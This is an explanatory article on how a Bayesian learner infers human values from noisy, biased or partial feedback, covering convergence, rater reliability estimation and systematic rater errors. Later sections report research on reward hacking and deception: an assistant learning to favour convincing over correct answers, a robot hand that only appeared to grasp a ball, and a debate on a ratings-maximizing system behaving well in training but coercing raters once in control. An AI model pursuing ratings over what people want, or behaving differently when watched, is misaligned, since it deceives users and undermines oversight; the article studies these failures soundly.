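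The table's unbroken run of plainer picks favors the true hypothesis more than most real feedback would. A user who wants plain language still picks the other draft one time in ten, so 20 plainer picks in a row have only a 12% chance. Each exception triples the odds of "short answers" against "plain language". With two exceptions in 20 picks, the expected number, belief in "short answers" is still 45%. With three in 30 it is 22%, and with four in 40 it is 8%. The divergence between the two hypotheses is only 0.12 nats per pick, so half-right values take many picks to eliminate.

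The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a more dramatic example in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft textbook chapter. A factory has eleven machines. Ten of them produce one defective part in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. An inspector takes a box of parts from an unknown machine. Before any testing, there is also a one-in-a-million chance that something has gone wrong and 99% of the parts are defective. The inspector then tests parts from the box, and every one is defective.

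For the first few tests, that remote possibility hardly matters. Belief in the one-in-three machine rises from 9% to 91% after seven defective parts. It then drops to 36% after eleven, when the one-in-a-million hypothesis has become the most probable. Jaynes called this the resurrection of a dead hypothesis.

Jaynes explained this reversal with an approximation. At any moment, a hypothesis gains or loses probability roughly as if the learner were comparing it only with its most probable rival. Each defective part doubles the odds of "one in three" against "one in six", but divides its odds against "99%" by about 3. As defective parts keep appearing, belief in "one in three" therefore rises while "one in six" is its main rival, and falls once "99%" becomes the main rival.

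How quickly the learner switches depends on which hypotheses it started with. *Learning as conditional inference* considers someone who takes a coin from a bank roll and gets 25 heads in a row. If the learner's prior is a single smooth curve tightly centered on a fair coin, its estimate of the chance of heads may move only from 50% to 56%. A person would conclude much sooner that it is a trick coin. To do the same, the learner needs a separate hypothesis for trick coins, even one with a very small starting probability.

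Ville's inequality does little to rule out this kind of false belief, because it limits how often labels favor a falsehood over the truth, and here they favor the truth from the start. Kerridge's law takes the prior into account, but its limit is too loose to be useful when the truth has a prior probability of 1%, let alone one in a million. A learner that gives the truth such a low prior may believe several wrong answers before it reaches the right one.

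### Why the learner cannot foresee the rise

Belief in a falsehood often rises before it falls, but the learner can't correct for this in advance because it doesn't know which of its beliefs is false.

After the user who wants short answers has made one mistake, the assistant is 80% sure of "thorough". By its own probabilities, the user has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of picking the longer draft next. That pick would raise the assistant's belief in "thorough" to 94%, while a pick of the shorter draft would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, which is its current belief.

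A Bayesian learner's current belief equals the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by the probability it assigns to each observation. This property is called conservation of expected evidence. If the learner expected the next label to make it more confident on average, it would already have reason to be more confident.

An observer who knows that the user wants short answers can predict that the assistant's belief in "thorough" will fall from 80% to 59% on average after the next pick, because that pick has only a 20% chance of being the longer draft. The assistant can't predict this fall because it doesn't know which kind of answer the user wants.

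The same applies to the half-right hypothesis, "short answers". At the start, the assistant assigns a 52% probability to the user picking the plainer draft and 48% to the other pick. The plainer pick would raise the probability of "short answers" to 12%, and the other would lower it to just under 6%. Weighted by how likely each pick is, these average 9%. The assistant's initial probability of eight plainer picks in a row is 1.3%, but the chance is 43% if the user really wants plain language.

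Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if the learner's likelihoods are accurate, the observer's expected value for the learner's belief in the truth after the next signal is never lower than the learner's current belief. They trace a stronger version, about the logarithm of the belief, to Alan Turing.

A learner's belief in the truth can rise on average even when most observations lower it. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that it lands on five 20% of the time, instead of one time in six. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw will not be a five, which will lower her belief that it is loaded to 9.6%. A five will raise it to 11.8%. Her belief after one throw will therefore average 10.06%, slightly higher than before, although the throw will probably mislead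 her. Feedback can work the same way when complaints are rare. Most sessions then pass without a complaint and move the learner slightly the wrong way, but an occasional complaint more than makes up for this.

Developers can also use conservation of expected evidence to detect problems. If a learner's beliefs regularly move in a direction that it did not expect from its own probabilities, its error model or its prior is probably wrong. The learner may also be influencing the feedback it receives, which a later section discusses.

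### When does the false belief fall?

A false belief will almost certainly fall eventually if the learner gives the truth some prior probability, its error model is correct, the errors are independent enough, and the teacher keeps answering questions that distinguish the truth from the alternatives.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the classic result on convergence in 1953. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2021), he showed that a Bayesian learner's belief in each hypothesis it is testing will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The only possible exceptions are sequences of data to which the learner gives a total probability of zero.

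Shalizi warns that these exceptions are not always harmless, because the truth may also have a prior probability of zero. A learner with a short list of hypotheses can avoid this by giving each one a positive probability. But if the hypotheses are all the weights from 0 to 1 that a user might put on brevity, no single weight has a positive probability. Later results, which Shalizi summarizes, instead require the learner to give some probability to every neighborhood of the truth, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also limit how much of the prior can go to very complex hypotheses.

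Belief in a false hypothesis can rise and stay high if the learner never considers the true one. In Jaynes's factory example, an inspector who left out the one-in-a-million hypothesis would be all but certain of the one-in-three machine after 50 defective parts in a row, with a remaining doubt of one part in 10¹⁴. Belief can also stay high when people keep making the same mistake, which a later section covers.

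An assistant with a moderately wrong error model can still recover from a false belief, but the limit on its chance of being misled is weaker. If it assumes a flip rate of 20% and the real rate is 30%, its belief still drifts toward the truth, at 0.55 nats per label instead of 0.83. But the chance of ever reaching 94% belief in the falsehood rises to (3/7)² = 18%, about three times the upper bound Ville's inequality would give if the error model were right. If the user gets more than half of the relevant questions wrong, additional labels move the assistant's belief toward the falsehood on average.

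Dependent errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a user labels ten pairs per session and misreads the instructions in one session out of five, getting every pair in it wrong. The user makes no other mistakes, so the overall flip rate is still 20%. An assistant that assumes independent errors will still recover eventually, because its average gain per label is unchanged. But if the first session is bad, the assistant will end it with odds of about a million to one against the truth. Overall, its chance of ever passing 94% belief in the falsehood is 25%, compared with 6% with independent errors.

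Errors don't have to be independent if the learner models the dependence correctly. Francetich and Kreps let signals depend on each other in any way, as long as the learner knows how likely each signal is given the earlier ones. An assistant that knew about the bad sessions would count each session as a single label. Shalizi proves convergence for many kinds of dependent data, provided that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation approaches a limit.

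Finally, the feedback has to remain informative. Pruss (2012) points out that belief in the truth may never approach certainty if experiments become less discriminating too quickly. Suppose the assistant's first question can move the log-odds by 1.39, and each later question can move them half as much as the one before. All the answers together can move the log-odds by at most 2.77, which is a factor of 16. An assistant that starts 99% sure of a falsehood will still favor it after infinitely many correct answers. Pruss adds that belief in the truth can't be certain to converge to zero if the likelihoods are correct. Kerridge's law gives a stronger result. Its limit shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so if the truth starts with a positive probability, the chance that belief in it converges to zero is itself zero.

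A learner can also prevent its own recovery if it stops asking questions. If the assistant starts at even odds and stops as soon as it is 94% sure of either answer, it will settle on the wrong one in about one case out of 17 and, without further questions, stay wrong.

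## How can the learner find out how reliable a teacher is?

In the examples so far, the assistant had an estimate of how often its user makes mistakes. A learner without one can treat the teacher's reliability as a second unknown and infer it from the same feedback. It gives a probability to every combination of a value hypothesis h and a reliability level r, and updates them all at once:

P(h, r | y) ∝ P(y | h, r) × P(h) × P(r)

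The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner still has to divide by the total. It then sums over all the reliability levels to get its belief in h. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, call this "doubly Bayesian" learning, because the learner updates its beliefs about the world and the source together.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that its user wants short answers. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that the user is careful and picks the right draft nine times in ten, and a 20% chance that the user picks at random. The user then picks the longer draft three times in a row.

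| Combination | Before | Chance of the three picks | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short answers, careful | 76% | 0.001 | 1% |
| Wants short answers, random | 19% | 0.125 | 43% |
| Wants thorough answers, careful | 4% | 0.729 | 53% |
| Wants thorough answers, random | 1% | 0.125 | 2% |

The assistant's probability that the user wants short answers falls to 45%. It would have fallen to 2.5% if the assistant had known that the user was careful. The probability that the user picks at random rises from 20% to 46%, because a user who wants short answers is more likely to make these three picks at random than by choosing carefully.

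A simpler learner might average the two kinds of user into a single flip rate of 18% and use the formula from earlier sections. Both learners would be at 81% after the first pick, but the simpler one would drop to 17% after the third because it treats the picks as independent. In fact, a user who guessed on the first pair probably guessed on the other two too. The joint calculation accounts for this, so the first pick divides the odds of "short" by 4.6, the second by 2.6 and the third by 2.0. The factor never falls below 1.8, because someone who picks at random rarely gives the same answer ten times in a row. If the user picked the longer draft ten times in a row, the joint calculation would put belief in "short" at 1.3%.

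### Distrusting a good teacher

Now suppose that the assistant's initial belief was wrong, and that those three picks came from a careful user who wants thorough answers. The arithmetic is the same, so the assistant still gives a false belief a probability of 45%, and it now suspects a careful user of guessing. That suspicion also reduces how much it learns from this user on other subjects. On an unrelated question where the assistant starts at even odds, the user's next pick will change the odds by a factor of only 2.5, compared with 9 for a user known to be careful.

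If the user had instead mistakenly picked the shorter draft three times, the learner's probability that the user is careful would have risen from 80% to 96%. A learner that is confident of something false gains trust in teachers who share its mistake and loses trust in those who correct it.

With these two types of user, correct feedback eventually leads the learner to the true value. It may not if the learner also allows for an inverted user, who picks the *wrong* draft nine times in ten. A careful user who wants thorough answers and an inverted user who wants short ones choose the longer draft equally often, so no number of picks can change the odds between them. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of "short", which is false, and considers only careful and inverted users. If it gives the inverted type a prior probability of 10%, its belief in "short" will settle at 68% however many correct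 picks it sees. If it gives the inverted type 1%, its belief will settle at 16%. The assistant will keep favoring the false value whenever the prior probability it gives the inverted type is higher than the 5% it gives to "short" being false.

### Known answers

The most direct way to measure a teacher's reliability is to ask questions whose answers the learner already knows. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default on many platforms that hire people to label data. If the learner initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, and a teacher gets c out of n test questions right, the learner's estimate of the teacher's accuracy is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A score of 18 out of 20 gives an estimate of 86%.

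Questions with known answers are harder to find when they concern what people value, and the available ones tend to be easy. In the FaceAge dataset, workers judged which of two photographed people was older, and its creators removed workers based on their answers for pairs with a large age difference. Under the Boltzmann model, a teacher with β = 1 gets 95% of questions right when the gap in value is 3, but only 62% when it is 0.5. A learner should therefore use test questions to estimate β. If it assumed that the teacher would be as accurate on hard questions as on the test, it would trust the answers to hard questions far too much.

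### Agreement between teachers

With several teachers, the learner can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat label the same large set of pairs, that their errors are independent, and that each errs equally often in both directions. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the pairs, Ann and Cat on 58%, and Ben and Cat on 56%.

Define a teacher's edge as a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who guesses. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the probability of this works out as

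P(1 and 2 agree) = (1 + a₁ × a₂) / 2

So the product of the edges is 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cat, and 0.12 for Ben and Cat. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of Ann's edge, so her edge is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cat. With only two teachers, the learner would know just one product and could not work out either edge from it.

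The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general version of this idea in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to people's preferences between language model responses. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to answer "A", "B" or "tie" when the true preference is A, B or a tie. The learner knows neither the tables nor the true preferences, so it alternates between them:

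1. It starts with a rough guess at each true preference, such as the majority vote.
2. It fills in each annotator's table by counting how often their labels match the current guesses.
3. It uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each true preference.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

An accurate annotator can then outvote several poor ones. If one person who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two people who are right 60% of the time pick B, the odds are 9 to 1.5², or 4 to 1, in favor of A. Each round of the procedure makes the recorded labels more probable, but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guess.

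Huang and colleagues used two datasets, one with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators and one with 11,824 comparisons. The average reliability scores were 0.65 and 0.62, while an annotator who ignored the responses would score 0.33. Taking reliability into account raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29% in the first dataset and to 32% in the second, where it had also been 12%. The researchers dropped the ties before training.

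In one test, a model trained on the first dataset using the researchers' method won 38.3% of comparisons against a reference model, after adjusting for length, compared with 35.6% for ordinary training. When the researchers removed only the reliability estimates from their method, the model won 35.8%. The estimates are least trustworthy for people who labeled only a few comparisons, and these people accounted for most of the very low reliability scores. The second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as a person.

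Shejole and colleagues give each worker a value of β instead of a table, from 1 for a good worker through 0 for a random one to −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse option. Estimating β made little difference on the FaceAge data, which has 250,249 comparisons by 4,091 workers. Their model put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The researchers then added simulated workers who clicked at random, always favored one side of the screen or gave inverted answers. When these made up 44% of all workers, the ordinary model did substantially worse, and models that estimated reliability performed best. In a further simulation, with β spread evenly from −1 to 1, models that ignored reliability did poorly even with 100,000 comparisons, because the answers of good workers and inverted workers largely cancelled out.

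Estimating reliability is therefore most useful when teachers differ a lot in how reliable they are. It also depends on agreement being a sign of accuracy. Teachers who share a mistake will look reliable (see the next section), and those who sincerely hold a minority view will look unreliable.

### When a less consistent teacher is more useful

Barnett and colleagues show that asking only the most consistent teacher is often not the best choice, even when the learner knows which teacher that is. They also prove that any mix of imperfect teachers is enough in the long run. If the learner knows each teacher's β, every β is positive and finite, and the learner gave the true reward some prior probability, its posterior converges to the true reward as the number of random questions grows.

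The proof uses the average gain per label from the last section, which is positive whenever the true reward and a false one imply different chances of picking each option. At β = 0 the gain is always zero, because the teacher is guessing. As β grows without limit, the gain shrinks to zero for any two rewards that rank the options the same way, because under either reward the teacher would then always pick the better option. A perfectly consistent teacher therefore shows only which option is better.

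Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 1 or 2. A teacher with β = 1 would pick A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. For a teacher with β = 4, the rates would be 98.2% and 99.97%, which are much harder to tell apart. If the gap is really 2, each answer from the first teacher gives the learner 0.067 nats of information on average, and each answer from the second gives only 0.016. But if the learner knew the gap was 1 and not which option was better, the second teacher's answers would give over eight times as much information as the first's.

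Barnett and colleagues simulated a learner that could choose which of 21 teachers to ask. The teachers' β values, which measure how consistently they answer, ranged from 0 to 4. The learner had to infer how much people care about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each of 100 questions, it chose the teacher whose answer it expected to improve its estimate the most. This method worked better than always asking the most consistent teacher, choosing a teacher at random, or always asking one with β = 1. The learner began with highly consistent teachers and moved to less consistent ones as its uncertainty shrank. However, it was given every teacher's exact β, and all the teachers shared the same values.

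### Reliability that depends on who is judging what

A single number per teacher is still a crude summary, because a nurse may judge medical answers well and legal answers badly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on the teacher's characteristics and learn it together with the reward. They keep the Boltzmann formula but replace β with a function σ(x), where x describes the teacher. This function can be negative, for teachers who tend to prefer the worse response. The learner alternates between updating its estimate of the reward with σ fixed and updating σ with the reward fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that this converges to the right answer if the starting estimates are close enough to it.

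The characteristics in x can include age and gender, which is risky because the model allows only one reward for everybody. If older users sincerely want something different from younger ones, the model can explain their choices only by assigning them low or negative reliability.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* focuses on what annotators know and proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

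Suppose annotators pick the more accurate of two responses only 55% of the time. They may hardly care about accuracy, or they may care a lot but be unable to spot the errors. A learner that assumes β = 1 will infer a gap in value of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 and conclude that they hardly care. If it knows that β is only 0.2 on factual questions, it will instead infer a gap of 1. Both explanations fit the 55% figure equally well, so the learner needs another source of information about what the annotators know.

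### What feedback alone cannot settle

The problem in that example is general, because β and the gap in reward appear in the Boltzmann formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving every β changes no prediction, so no amount of feedback can separate the two. To deal with this, Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to a standard spread after each round of estimation, and Liu and colleagues fix part of σ(x) in advance.

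The learner can still compare teachers. If two teachers have the same values, and one picks A 88% of the time while the other picks it 73% of the time, the first has twice the β of the second. *Relatively Rational* uses this to estimate the ratios between several teachers' β values. The learner can also tell when one gap in value is twice as large as another. It can rank options without the missing scale, but needs it to weigh the reward against something measured in other units, such as the time it takes to ask another question.

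Standardizing the spread doesn't determine the sign. The learner's predictions stay the same if it reverses the sign of every reward and every β, which turns good options into bad ones and careful teachers into teachers who tend to choose the worse option. The agreement method has the same problem. If Ann, Ben and Cat were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often as if they were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time.

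A learner learns less from feedback the more freely it can attribute disagreement to teacher error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability weight, from 1 if the label matches the true preference to 0 if the label reverses it. Without further restrictions, a learner could keep any reward by setting the weight to 0 for each label that disagreed with it. The method works only because it assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalizes departures from that assumption.

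*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the extreme case of a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. It describes the person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, because some planner leads from it to exactly those actions. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same actions regardless.

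Preferring the simplest explanation of a user's choices doesn't settle how reliable the user is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If a user picks short drafts, the sensible explanation is that they like short answers and usually choose well. But the paper shows that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the user values nothing and picks short drafts by reflex, or that they value doing precisely what they do and so never make a mistake. Another explanation, that the user hates short answers and always acts against their own wishes, is about as simple as the sensible one, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs.

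Regret is the reward a system loses by not acting in the best possible way. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the learner does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behavior.

In a forum post about the same result, Armstrong gives an example with three buttons. An agent keeps pressing the first button until an observer presses the third. It then switches to the second, and switches back if the observer presses the third again. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the observer is overriding its wishes, perhaps it wants to press the second and the observer is freeing it to do so, or perhaps the observer is changing what it wants. Even someone who knew the agent's complete program would still have to choose between these descriptions.

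The result holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias must contain, such as exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. In a note to Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine learning systems favor simple solutions, though he considers it suggestive.

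Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that values can be learned from minimal assumptions about people and enough data. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and they often reach the same judgements. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

For ordinary feedback, the modest assumption that teachers are right more often than wrong helps a lot. It rules out the reversed solution for Ann, Ben and Cat. The learner doesn't have to be certain of it. If the assistant starts at even odds between "short" and "thorough" and gives a 1% chance to an inverted user, enough feedback will make it 99% sure of the right answer, but no surer. However, the assumption only settles whether the labels are mostly right or mostly reversed. The assistant still can't tell from it whether a user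 who picks longer medical answers wants the detail or mistakes length for expertise.

### How people judge unreliable sources

Psychologists have tested how well people solve the joint problem themselves. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, participants played citizens of an alien planet who had to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better. In each round, a news station showed them how many of its five experts endorsed each policy, and they rated their confidence. They met four stations, for 28 rounds each, without being told what kind each one was:

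- The helpful station's experts endorsed the better policy 75% of the time.
- The random station's experts did so 50% of the time.
- The opposite station's experts did so 25% of the time, which makes them as informative as the helpful ones to anyone who reverses their advice.
- The blue-biased station's experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better, and 50% of the time when green was.

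Feedback from the biased station is the hardest to interpret. Three endorsements of blue and two of green from this station favor green by about 4 to 1, even though they look like mild support for blue.

In the first experiment, 123 people learned the right answer after every round. They came to rely on the helpful station, gave less weight to the random one and did the reverse of what the opposite one advised. By the end, they were almost as accurate with the opposite station as with the helpful one. Only a few noticed that another station was biased towards blue. When its experts split three to two for blue, participants were on average nearly undecided, although they should have leaned towards green.

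In the second experiment, 111 people saw a second panel instead of the right answer, and they knew its experts were right 75% of the time. This is closer to a value learner's situation, since a value learner isn't shown the true values. An ideal Bayesian learner would have done almost as well as before, but the participants did clearly worse. The opposite station misled them so often in the first half of its rounds that they scored below chance. By the end they mostly ignored it, and on average they showed no sign of having noticed the blue bias.

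Schulz and colleagues also estimated what participants believed before seeing any evidence. On average, participants expected a station's experts to be right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. These expectations hurt them in a task where only one station in four was simply helpful, but Schulz and colleagues suggest that trusting by default is sensible in most social settings. Such starting beliefs are also the kind of shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires.

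*Disinformation elicits learning biases* told participants how often each source lied, so they didn't have to work out its reliability. In its main study, 204 people chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They learned whether they had won only from computerized agents, one of which was always truthful, one truthful 75% of the time and one truthful 50% of the time. Reports from the last agent were no better than coin flips, so an ideal learner would have ignored them.

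The researchers measured how much each report changed the log-odds that a participant would choose the same machine again.

| How often the agent tells the truth | Effect of a reported win | Effect of a reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.03 |

Participants learned more from more truthful agents, as they should. But they also learned from the coin-flip agent when it reported a win. They barely reacted to losses reported by either lying agent, as though they accepted good news and attributed bad news to lying. The Bayesian models predicted a slight bias in the opposite direction. A habit of repeating earlier choices could explain some of this pattern, but it did not explain all of it in the researchers' simulations.

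An earlier study with 104 people found no learning from the coin-flip agent. Its participants tracked only one pair of machines at a time, while those in the main study tracked three, so the extra load may have made useless reports harder to ignore. The instructions also said that this agent lied half the time, and some people may not have realized that this made its reports worthless.

In both studies, people overreacted to the truthful agent compared with the Bayesian models. In the main study, the effect was strongest just after an unreliable report about the same pair of machines. Participants also gave more weight than the models predicted to reports that were more likely to be true, given how often the machine really paid out. They appear to have discounted surprising reports from doubtful sources more than the evidence justified, though an ideal learner would also discount such reports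 to some extent.

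## What if people make the same mistake every time?

Suppose a user approves or rejects each of an assistant's answers to factual questions. The user wants accurate answers but can't check 30% of them, such as those about foreign tax law. The user approves all of these because they look right, but a third are wrong. The user therefore wrongly approves one in ten of all the answers, and makes no other mistakes.

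The assistant can tell which answers are right. It assumes that the user mislabels answers at random 10% of the time, which is exactly how often the user's labels are wrong. It considers two hypotheses about what the user values. Under "accuracy", the user wants answers that are right. Under "looks", the user wants answers that still look right after whatever checking they can do. The second seems an odd thing to want, so the assistant gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand.

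The two hypotheses predict the same label for most answers, because an answer that the user can check looks right only if it is right. They differ on wrong answers that the user can't check. The probability that the user approves one of these is 10% under "accuracy" and 90% under "looks", so each approval multiplies the odds in favor of "looks" by 9.

| Wrong answers approved | Belief in "looks" |
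|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

Six such approvals take about 60 questions, and by then the odds are about 530 to 1 in favor of "looks". The odds keep rising as long as the user keeps answering.

If the user made random mistakes at the same overall rate, one answer in ten regardless of topic, the chance of approving all six of these wrong answers would be one in a million. The systematic mistakes do more harm because they all fall on the only questions that separate the two hypotheses.

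Repeating the question, or asking other raters who can't check tax law either, only adds more misleading evidence. Five approvals of a single wrong answer multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, which raises the assistant's probability for the false conclusion from one in a thousand to 98%.

Measuring reliability by agreement, as in the last section, makes things worse. Five raters with the same blind spot always agree, so the method estimates that each is 100% accurate. If a tax lawyer joins them and labels everything correctly, the lawyer agrees with them on only 90% of answers, so the method estimates the lawyer's accuracy at 90%, the lowest in the group.

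### Where the posterior ends up

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about such cases in 1966. It covers misspecification, in which none of the learner's hypotheses, combined with its error model, describes the process that really produces the feedback. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior still concentrates on one hypothesis. It is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process:

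h* = the h that minimizes D(P‖Q_h)

Here P gives the real probabilities of the labels, and Q_h gives the probabilities the learner predicts under hypothesis h. Shalizi extends the result to many kinds of dependent data.

In the example, "looks" gives a probability of 0.9 to every label the user produces, so its divergence is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per answer. "Accuracy" gives 0.9 to nine labels in ten and 0.1 to the tenth, so its divergence is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. Both hypotheses wrongly include random slips, which this user never makes, but "looks" is closer to the user's actual behavior. The gap of 0.22 nats per answer adds up to 13.2 nats after 60 answers, which corresponds to the factor of about 530,000 that overcame the prior.

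According to Berk's theorem, the learner comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the labels, even though that hypothesis may describe the user's values poorly. "Accuracy" describes those values perfectly, but it predicts the labels less well because the learner has paired it with the wrong account of the user's mistakes.

The gap widens if the assistant estimates the flip rate. Under "looks", the best estimate is zero, which reduces the divergence to zero, while under "accuracy" the best estimate is still 10% and the divergence stays at 0.325. The assistant will therefore conclude that its user is perfectly consistent and likes convincing answers.

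The assistant can sometimes reach the right hypothesis despite a systematic error. Suppose the user now catches some of the wrong answers about tax law, each with the same independent chance. If the user catches more than half, "accuracy" becomes the closer hypothesis and the assistant eventually settles on it. If the user catches exactly half, the two hypotheses are equally close and the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. The assistant can then become nearly certain of one hypothesis, and later of the other, without ever settling.

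### A hypothesis that explains the mistakes

The obvious fix is to add the missing explanation, "can't check", in which the user wants accurate answers but can't recognize errors about tax law. It predicts the same approvals as "looks", with the same 10% of random slips.

Suppose the assistant gives "can't check" a prior probability of 5%, "looks" 0.1%, and "accuracy" the rest. After the same six approvals, "can't check" has risen to 98% and "looks" to 2%, while "accuracy" has fallen almost to zero. The odds of "can't check" over "looks" are still 50 to 1, as they were at the start, and will stay there however many answers the user labels. If the prior for "can't check" had been one in 100,000, the assistant would have favored "looks" by 100 to 1.

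This is a small case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the two hypotheses give every label the same probability. But when a wrong answer about tax law sounds better than the correct one, the assistant should give the correct answer if "can't check" is true and the more convincing one if "looks" is true.

If the assistant points out an error and the user withdraws their approval, the assistant still can't tell whether the user wants answers to be right or only to look right, because the answer no longer looks right either. It could ask whether the user wants to hear about such errors in future. Someone who only wants answers to look right has little reason to say yes, although some people might say yes because it sounds better.

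The new hypothesis also has to specify in advance which topics the user can't check, or the assistant could use it to dismiss any criticism.

### The debate over biased ratings

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. He thinks a system that learned this explanation perfectly, and then did everything it could to get high ratings, would kill the raters.

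The part about learning the errors fits Berk's result, provided that the system can represent those errors. The part about death needs further steps, which Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss in a forum dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it seems that people would lose value only where the model is wrong.

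Wentworth answers that an approximation is harmless only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that in some situations ratings are very far from what people want. His everyday example is a theme park visit where waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what the visitor remembers. A more powerful system could find much larger gaps between ratings and what people want. If it pursued the ratings themselves, it might force raters to press the approval button or fill the database with approvals.

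Tyre objects that raters would punish anything of this kind in training. Wentworth replies that a system with a good model of its training would avoid such actions in simulations, where real raters would mark it down, but could still take them once it controlled the real raters. Tyre then suggests that a system might learn a simple aversion to hurting people before it can model its raters, and that this aversion might last. Wentworth expects such habits to matter less in systems that rely on general planning, though he says this depends partly on whether AI starts improving itself rapidly during training or only after release. Tyre concludes that the argument is a good guess about superintelligent systems, but expects surprises.

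Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about what would happen if a system tried hard to maximize ratings, not about whether training on ratings produces such a system.

Critics of the claim point out that neural networks have learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If networks can learn despite that much noise, a few biased ratings might seem unlikely to do much damage.

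But this tolerance depends on the correct label remaining the most common one for each kind of image. When researchers biased the wrong labels toward a single alternative until it was as common as the correct label, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. In the tax example, the user mislabels every wrong answer about tax law. The digit results are good evidence that networks can average out random errors, but they provide little evidence about cases where most raters are wrong.

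In OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, whose mistakes were not random. Judging roughly from the charts for language tasks, the weak model was right 60% of the time, and a mid-sized student repeated 70% of its mistakes. Those copied mistakes would account for 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. These results support the claim that models learn their teachers' systematic errors, but they also suggest that Bayesian theory overstates how completely they do so.

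Tyre also asks whether all-knowing raters would solve the problem. Wentworth says that they would mostly solve this particular problem, but that "happy people" and "ratings that indicate happy people" would then match perfectly in training. The ratings alone would not determine which of the two the system pursued, just as the user's labels could not separate "looks" from "can't check".

### Raters who see only part of what happened

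In an early experiment with human feedback, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters watched it on video and sometimes approved when the hand was between the camera and the ball but not grasping it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this kind of mistake mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They model raters who reason well but see only part of what happened.

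Let s be the full sequence of events, G(s) its value to the rater, and o what the rater sees. The rater gives each possible sequence a probability B(s | o) and values the observation at the average:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The rater then chooses between two observations by the Boltzmann formula, using V in place of the reward. A standard reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns V(o), how good the events looked, and treats it as G(s), how good they were.

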